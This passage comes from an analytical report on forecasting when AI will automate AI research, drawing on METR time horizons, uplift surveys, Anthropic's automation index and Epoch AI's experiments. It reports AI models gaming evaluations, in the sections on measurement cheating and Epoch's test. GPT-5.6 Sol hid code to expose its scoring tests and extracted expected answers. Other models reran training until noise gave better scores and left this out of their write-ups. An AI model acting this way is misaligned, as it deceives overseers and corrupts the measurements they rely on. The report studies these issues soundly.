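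4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months the horizon is infinite. Most of the growth comes near the end. The first seven doublings take 21 months, so the horizon reaches one working year only seven months earlier than on the steady trend. Twenty doublings take 35 months, and by then the horizon has grown from 16 hours to more than 8,000 working years. An infinite horizon means only that the agent's chance of success stays above 50% however long the task is, not that the agent is infinitely intelligent.

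Forecasters call such growth superexponential. The AI Futures Project, which assumed it in *AI 2027*, has argued that each doubling should require fewer new skills than the one before. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project too, but an agent that can only write short scripts has to learn planning and error correction before it can build a whole program. Another argument is that if developers eventually build AI that matches skilled people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. Growth would then have to become superexponential at some point, though it may not have done so yet.

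Some of the data are consistent with accelerating growth in task length. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of curves also found that accelerating curves predicted task length better than a straight line did.

However, the doubling time may have shortened only once, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will be a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but it is the same as the figure implied by GPT-4 and GPT-5. That looks more like a single switch to a faster steady rate than a doubling time that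 keeps shrinking.

Measuring tasks by the time humans need may also make progress appear to accelerate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but climbed steadily outside that range. An agent can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, so some of the growth in those years required little improvement in ability. But this cannot explain the growth since then, which continued at a similar pace. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 3.7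 months.

The record is too short to show whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months, the first three take 12 months on a steady trend and 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. Noise in the measurements easily hides that five-week difference. Yet in the AI Futures Project's model, changing how much each doubling shortens can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

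### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, just after adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Evaluators need many tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent fails half the time, and strong agents now finish most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

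The estimates become less certain as the test suite runs out of tasks long enough to challenge new models. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. The researcher who explained the figure had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

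Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values, horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of its time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers train on for commercial reasons.

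Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may penalise a model that could have solved the task honestly.

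The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each one as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons were less robust, and would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only successful times makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

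A factor of 2.3 affects a forecast fairly little. It is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a date by about five months at the recent pace. Errors that grow with task length would matter more, because they change the slope. One such error, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would have been faster than the chart shows.

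### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The contractors also start without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to work that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might finish the same work much sooner.

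Companies' own data suggest a large gap between the length of task AI can finish in their internal work and the length extrapolated from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their internal work. Faisal reports that the task length at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

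Naam did not compare these figures with METR measurements of the same models. The longer horizons are reconstructed from ECI scores, which adds another uncertain step. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to requests no agent could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, it cannot reach 80% at any task length.

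Even if the gap is real, its effect on a forecast depends on whether it is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast by about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continued, the delay would keep growing and METR's doubling time would be too short for real work. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it is more relevant to automated research than another measurement on clean tasks would be.

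Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. At the recent pace, a horizon takes 13 months to grow tenfold. A forecast for the Automated Coder can reasonably start from the software horizon, but a forecast for AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything has to allow for the slowest field that matters.

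### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues addressed the first two of these weaknesses, the ceiling and the cleanness of the tasks, in METR's capability update of November 20, 2026. They added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that require judgement. The working-week figure is based on the new long tasks, which raise the ceiling but make the measurement less accurate, since most of the human times are now estimates. A systematic error in the estimates for the longest tasks would affect the newest models most, and could bend the trend up or down.

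In one of the judgement tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline above METR's bar on evaluation design, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few judgement tasks to fit a growth rate to them, even though the ability to choose what to study is what separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder.

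METR has begun to supplement the single horizon figure. For its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used just five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The November update also includes an index called MCI, which has the same threshold problem as ECI.

### How long a horizon would be enough

Forecasters disagree about the required horizon by a factor of a thousand or more. The table shows how long agents would take to reach four possible thresholds from a 40-hour horizon. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

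| Horizon required | Doublings | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling | Months with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 2.1 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 working year | 5.6 | 23 | 40 | 18 |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | 36 | 63 | 24 |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | 49 | 86 | 29 |

A low threshold is plausible if companies can divide programming into pieces and give each piece to a different agent, because few pieces of coding take one person more than a few months. People would still set the direction, which the definition of the Automated Coder allows.

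A higher threshold may be needed because the Automated Coder has to replace a company's whole coding staff, and a 50% success rate on clean tasks falls well short of that. If the work needs 80% reliability on year-long tasks, and the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, the 50% horizon has to reach about ten years. Messy work and a large existing codebase could raise that by another factor of ten or more. A threshold of 100 years would then correct for what METR's tasks leave out, even though no programmer takes on a 100-year task.

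There may also be no finite threshold. If real programming requires a skill that the tasks don't test, such as finding out what colleagues actually want, developers could lengthen the measured horizon indefinitely without producing an Automated Coder. A forecaster might also require an AI that matches people at every length of task, in which case the threshold is infinite and only superexponential growth would give a date.

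Forecasters need to choose the required task length and the shape of growth together. Raising the required length from one month to 100 years delays the milestone by 41 months if every doubling takes four months, but by only 21 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Forecasters who expect strongly superexponential growth can therefore be very unsure about the required length and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. For those who expect steady doubling, the same uncertainty spreads the forecast over several years.

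## How much research work AI does and how much it speeds researchers up

A time horizon describes an agent's performance on test tasks, so a forecaster has to guess how much of a company's real work the agent could do. Two other variables are measured on the work itself. One is the share of research tasks AI does or code it writes, and the other is uplift, which is how much AI speeds researchers up. The share doesn't determine the uplift, because AI can write most of a company's code while its researchers get only two or three times as much done.

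### From share to speed-up

Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours. AI now does a share s of it in no time, and the rest takes as long as before. The researcher needs 100 × (1 − s) hours, so:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

A share of 50% gives a speed-up of 2, 90% gives 10 and 99% gives 100. Each extra percentage point adds more to the speed-up as the share rises. Going from 50% to 51% raises the speed-up from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. A small error in estimating a high share therefore causes a large error in the speed-up. If the share is between 85% and 95%, the speed-up is between about 7 and 20.

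The formula uses the share of work AI does, measured by the time that work would take without AI, but companies usually publish a share of something else, such as lines of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Putting 80% into the formula gives a speed-up of 5, but researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. If coding took half their time, 80% of the code would be only 40% of their work, and the speed-up would be 1.7, or 2 if AI wrote all the code.

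AI's share of the work also takes people some time, because they have to explain each task, review the result and fix mistakes. If this takes a fraction r of the time that the task itself used to take, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + r × s)

With a share of 90% and an r of 20%, the speed-up is 3.6 instead of 10. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as its agents wrote more code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to monitor the agents, which is work that did not exist before.

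AI tends to take over the easiest tasks first. If AI does 80% of the tasks on a list, but those tasks took only half the hours, the whole list gets done twice as fast. Deciding what to try next is harder to hand over. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

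Researchers' output can also rise by more than the formula predicts, because they use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes had some value, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. Workers seem to distinguish between speed and value. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

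### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much extra research it represents, using a standard economic equation:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

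Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This equation assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied how easily it can, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a plausible range. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code means AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold gain per hour explains the same rise.

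At the extreme, each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work, as the 1/(1 − s) formula assumes. Code output could then at most double, so an eightfold rise rules this case out unless much of the new code contributes little to research.

Some of the extra code probably contributes little. AI is likely to speed up low-stakes code more than code that matters, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. A rough figure from one of METR's trials is 1.8 times as many, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, well below both the eightfold rise in code and the fivefold speed-up that an 80% share seems to imply.

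### Randomised trials with software developers

METR has measured uplift more directly with an experiment. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date because it describes the models of early 2025, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about surveys.

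METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers, a speed-up factor of about 1.2 (1/0.82), and 4% less for the new ones, a factor of about 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

The true speed-ups were probably higher, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, which kept tenfold speed-ups out of the average. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

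*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* is a 2026 reanalysis meant to account for the missing developers and tasks. It used deliberately high values for their speed-ups and still found an overall speed-up of only about 20%. But those values were based on effects that METR had observed, so the reanalysis may have missed very large speed-ups on work that developers kept out of the trial.

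The selection problem gets worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial is least reliable when uplift is large. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose.

### What Anthropic's employees report

The AI Futures Project cites surveys of Anthropic staff in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x within seven months. The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. By November, according to Cotra, employees were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from Anthropic's internal models.

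An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because ten people have to divide the work and coordinate, so they get less than ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

Rearranging the formula gives the share of work that AI would have to do, 1 − 1/uplift. This share is 20% for an uplift of 1.25, 75% for an uplift of 4 and 92% for an uplift of 12. At an uplift of 12, people would have 3 hours and 20 minutes to do their part of a project that once took a 40-hour week, including checking the AI's work.

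There are good reasons to discount these figures. Anthropic itself expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below 4. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts the fourfold figure, since a real gain of that size would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is also lower, although it covers a slightly later period and only AI's help with code.

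The reports from November have some independent support. Cotra based her own figure of about ten on the pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic, not on what employees said.

The growth of reported uplift may be more reliable than its level. If employees always exaggerate their extra output by the same factor, that factor cancels when a forecaster compares two surveys. Extra output is uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no effect. Reported extra output rose from 0.25 to 3 between the surveys, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months. From March to early November it rose from 3 to 11, or one doubling about every four months. The slowdown may not be real, because the later figure comes from informal remarks instead of a poll.

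### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its research work AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated the task was.

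The grades follow a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. One level below that, AI "leads", which 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* as people giving high-level instructions and supervising while AI does most of the work. By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

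The speed-up this implies depends almost entirely on which level counts as AI doing the work. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.35 for 26% and 10 for 90%. Neither is a good estimate, because people still spend time on tasks that Claude leads, and Claude saves some time on tasks where it only collaborates. The index measures how people and AI divide the work, but a forecaster would also need to know how long people spend at each level.

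Having one Claude model grade another's contribution could bias the index, though outside evaluators could check a sample of the grades. A subtler problem is that a task list drawn from July 2026 includes work that people took on because they had agents to do it. Such work raises AI's share without replacing anything people did before.

Some forecasters have already extrapolated the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The published figures, 1% in February and 26% in August, are consistent with a wide range of dates. A straight line through them reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-curve reaches it in early 2027.

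Companies also publish measures of how much their staff use AI. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. The Decoder reports that tokens generated per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. These measures are weaker evidence of uplift, because an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to both totals without saving anyone time.

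### Epoch AI's test of research without people

Claude's failure to reach the top level of the index fits the result of an Epoch AI experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

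Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of Sol's method that fell within the rules achieved 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. A researcher who relied on such agents would have to check every result, so r in the formula would be high.

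Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. Making a known idea work was therefore an obstacle for the models, in addition to coming up with the idea.

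Anthropic got a much better result when it had teams of Claude agents research a different problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. One success and one failure are too few to estimate what share of research projects AI could do alone.

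AI can give researchers a high uplift without doing whole projects alone. If supplying the ideas and spotting the bad results takes researchers a tenth of the time a project used to take, their uplift can approach 10, even though the models would fail without them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average when tested on Epoch AI's own work. That figure cannot go into the formula as a share either, because someone has to find and fix the other 35%.

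Epoch AI's result is harder to reconcile with an uplift of 12. Either inventing, testing and honestly assessing new methods would have to account for less than a twelfth of the time researchers spent working before they used AI, or Anthropic's internal models would have to be much better at these tasks than the models in the test. The second explanation is plausible, since companies have stronger models than the ones they release.

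### A forecast with three parameters

The AI Futures Project turned uplift into a forecasting variable in August 2026. Its simple model predicts the date of the Automated Coder from coding uplift, meaning the speed-up on programming alone. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to milestone = doubling time × log2((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

One reason to subtract 1 comes from the speed-up formula. If uplift is 1/(1 − s), then uplift minus 1 is s/(1 − s), the ratio of AI's share to the human share. This ratio grows exponentially when a technology's share of the work follows a standard S-curve from almost none to almost all. The group's full model uses a slightly different S-curve, which heads for a level above 100%, so AI eventually does all the coding. The ratio's doubling time shrinks as that point approaches.

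Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. It would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. By the simple formula, AI's share of coding would rise from 50% to 95%.

The table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

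| Change | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Present uplift 12 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Doubling time 2 months | 4.2 | 8 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 |
| Threshold 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Threshold 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Threshold 100 | 6.6 | 33 |

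The threshold matters less here than in a forecast from task length, because few people would put it outside about 10 to 100. Kokotajlo chose 20 partly because the group's full model gives 32. He thought the real value was a little lower, since that model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

The wait is proportional to the doubling time. The raw survey figures gave a doubling time of about two months, but the higher survey figure came from staff using Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index. If the model had arrived on trend, the surveys would have been about a year apart and the doubling time would have been 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

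The present value is the least certain of the three, and small differences have large effects when it is near 1. The speed-ups of 1.04 and 1.2 in METR's second trial are hard to tell apart statistically, but choosing one over the other moves the forecast date of the milestone by almost a year. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and gave weight to higher estimates, including the fourfold survey result and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

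Forecasters can also define coding uplift differently. In Kwa's simplest version, which assumes every line of code is worth as much as before, AI had made each hour of coding eight times as productive by the second quarter of 2026. Starting a forecast from an uplift of 8 instead of 2 makes the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder 14 months earlier. Much of the disagreement about current uplift is therefore about how much the extra code is worth.

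Kokotajlo's values imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 in November 2026, when Anthropic's employees were reporting an uplift of 12 for their work as a whole. Coding uplift should be higher than overall uplift, because AI helps more with code than with most other research work. If coding uplift had been 12 and the other two values were right, the Automated Coder would arrive in about March 2027. If employees were exaggerating their extra output about sevenfold, the forecast of May 2028 would still hold.

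## The overall pace of AI progress and the part due to AI

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which capability is rising, divided by the rate in some earlier period. A pace of 2 means that one year now brings as much improvement as two years did then. Takeoff is itself a change in this rate, so no other variable is causally closer to takeoff. Uplift is less directly related, because a company can make its researchers far more productive and still improve its models only somewhat faster.

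A forecaster who knows the pace can get the length of a takeoff by division:

calendar time = years of progress at the old rate / pace of progress

If getting from AI that can do a company's research to superintelligence would take ten years at the old rate of progress, it would take five years at twice that rate and one year at ten times that rate.

The pace is hard to measure because it compares two noisy growth rates. It also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so progress at twice the 2025 rate would be nearly four times as fast as in 2023.

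### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

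METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the later rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost three years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

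The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier figures, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make a shared scale a poorer guide to Anthropic's progress.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They based this judgement partly on evidence other than benchmarks, most of which is secret.

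Part of the measured acceleration could be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the rate otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this, because they kept rising quickly afterwards. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's model reports, to 1.9.

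A smaller jump is still possible. dprkay, a pseudonymous forum writer who redrew METR's chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. Using that fit would make little difference to a forecast, because gaining another 30 points would take about 14 months at 1.63 times the old rate, compared with about 12 months at 1.9 times. At the old rate, it would take about 24 months.

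### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says they also covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration.

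Outsiders can partly check the acceleration in benchmark scores, because Epoch AI publishes scores for the released models. They cannot check the two conclusions that matter most for takeoff: that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, and that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the second conclusion to METR.

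Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which gave it a financial interest in how the findings looked.

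A committee of the British parliament has asked for METR's full report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. The company's letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard to verify. The committee chair's reply, sent the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asks for a confidential copy by December 11.

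### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra derived her tenfold uplift from the pace of progress in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from hardware. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute:

speed-up in efficiency gains = 1 + (pace − 1) / efficiency's share of earlier growth

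If efficiency gains supplied half of the earlier growth, they must come 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two-thirds, they must come 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 for this step, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the pace and about AI's share.

The second step goes from efficiency gains to labour. Cotra's square-root formula for labour and experiment compute is one case of a more general equation, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

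rate of efficiency gains ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, determines how much extra labour helps when experiment compute stays the same. To make efficiency gains m times as fast with the same compute, a company needs m^(1/a) times as much labour. With Cotra's equal weighting, a is 0.5, so the company needs m² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much for m between 2 and 3.

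The third step allows for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, Anthropic's hiring and growing supply of compute offset them. When efficiency improves faster, easy discoveries also run out faster, but the human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency normally triples each year, and that each tripling takes twice as much labour as the last to achieve in the same time. Hiring normally supplies that doubling. If efficiency gains become 2.5 times as fast, AI must at first multiply labour by 2.5², or 6.25. Over the following year, efficiency triples two and a half times, so the labour needed grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or 5.7, while hiring still supplies a factor of 2. AI must therefore multiply labour by about 10.5 after six months and 18 after a year. Cotra's figure of ten similarly allows for several months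 of faster progress.

In this model, the pace stays at 2 only if uplift keeps growing. If uplift stopped rising, the pace would gradually fall back, even though researchers would still be far more productive than before.

The answer is sensitive to the labour exponent. The table shows the labour required before diminishing returns.

| Labour exponent | Efficiency gains 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
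|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Ryan Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.55 in a similar model, which lowers Cotra's range only slightly. A researcher who thinks experiments are the main constraint would choose a lower exponent, and would then have to believe either that AI has sped up Anthropic's staff enormously or that something else caused much of the acceleration.

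Uncertainty about the pace matters as much. If the exponent is 0.5 and efficiency supplied half of the earlier growth, a pace of 1.3 requires only 2.6 times the labour, while a pace of 3 requires 25 times. Neither pace would have surprised METR. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

She notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report. That number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. If we run the calculation forwards and ignore diminishing returns, an uplift of 12 gives a pace of 2.2, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter gives 1.3. The two uplift figures differ almost fivefold, yet METR could not confidently rule out either resulting pace.

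The equation also assumes that a company can always make up for scarce compute with more labour, though it takes increasing amounts of labour to do so. If each idea instead needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour eventually adds nothing. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace from extra labour alone rules out the strongest versions of this view, in which growth in labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster too. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, as could a lack of larger training runs if the best algorithms work only at greater scale.

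### How much of the acceleration AI caused

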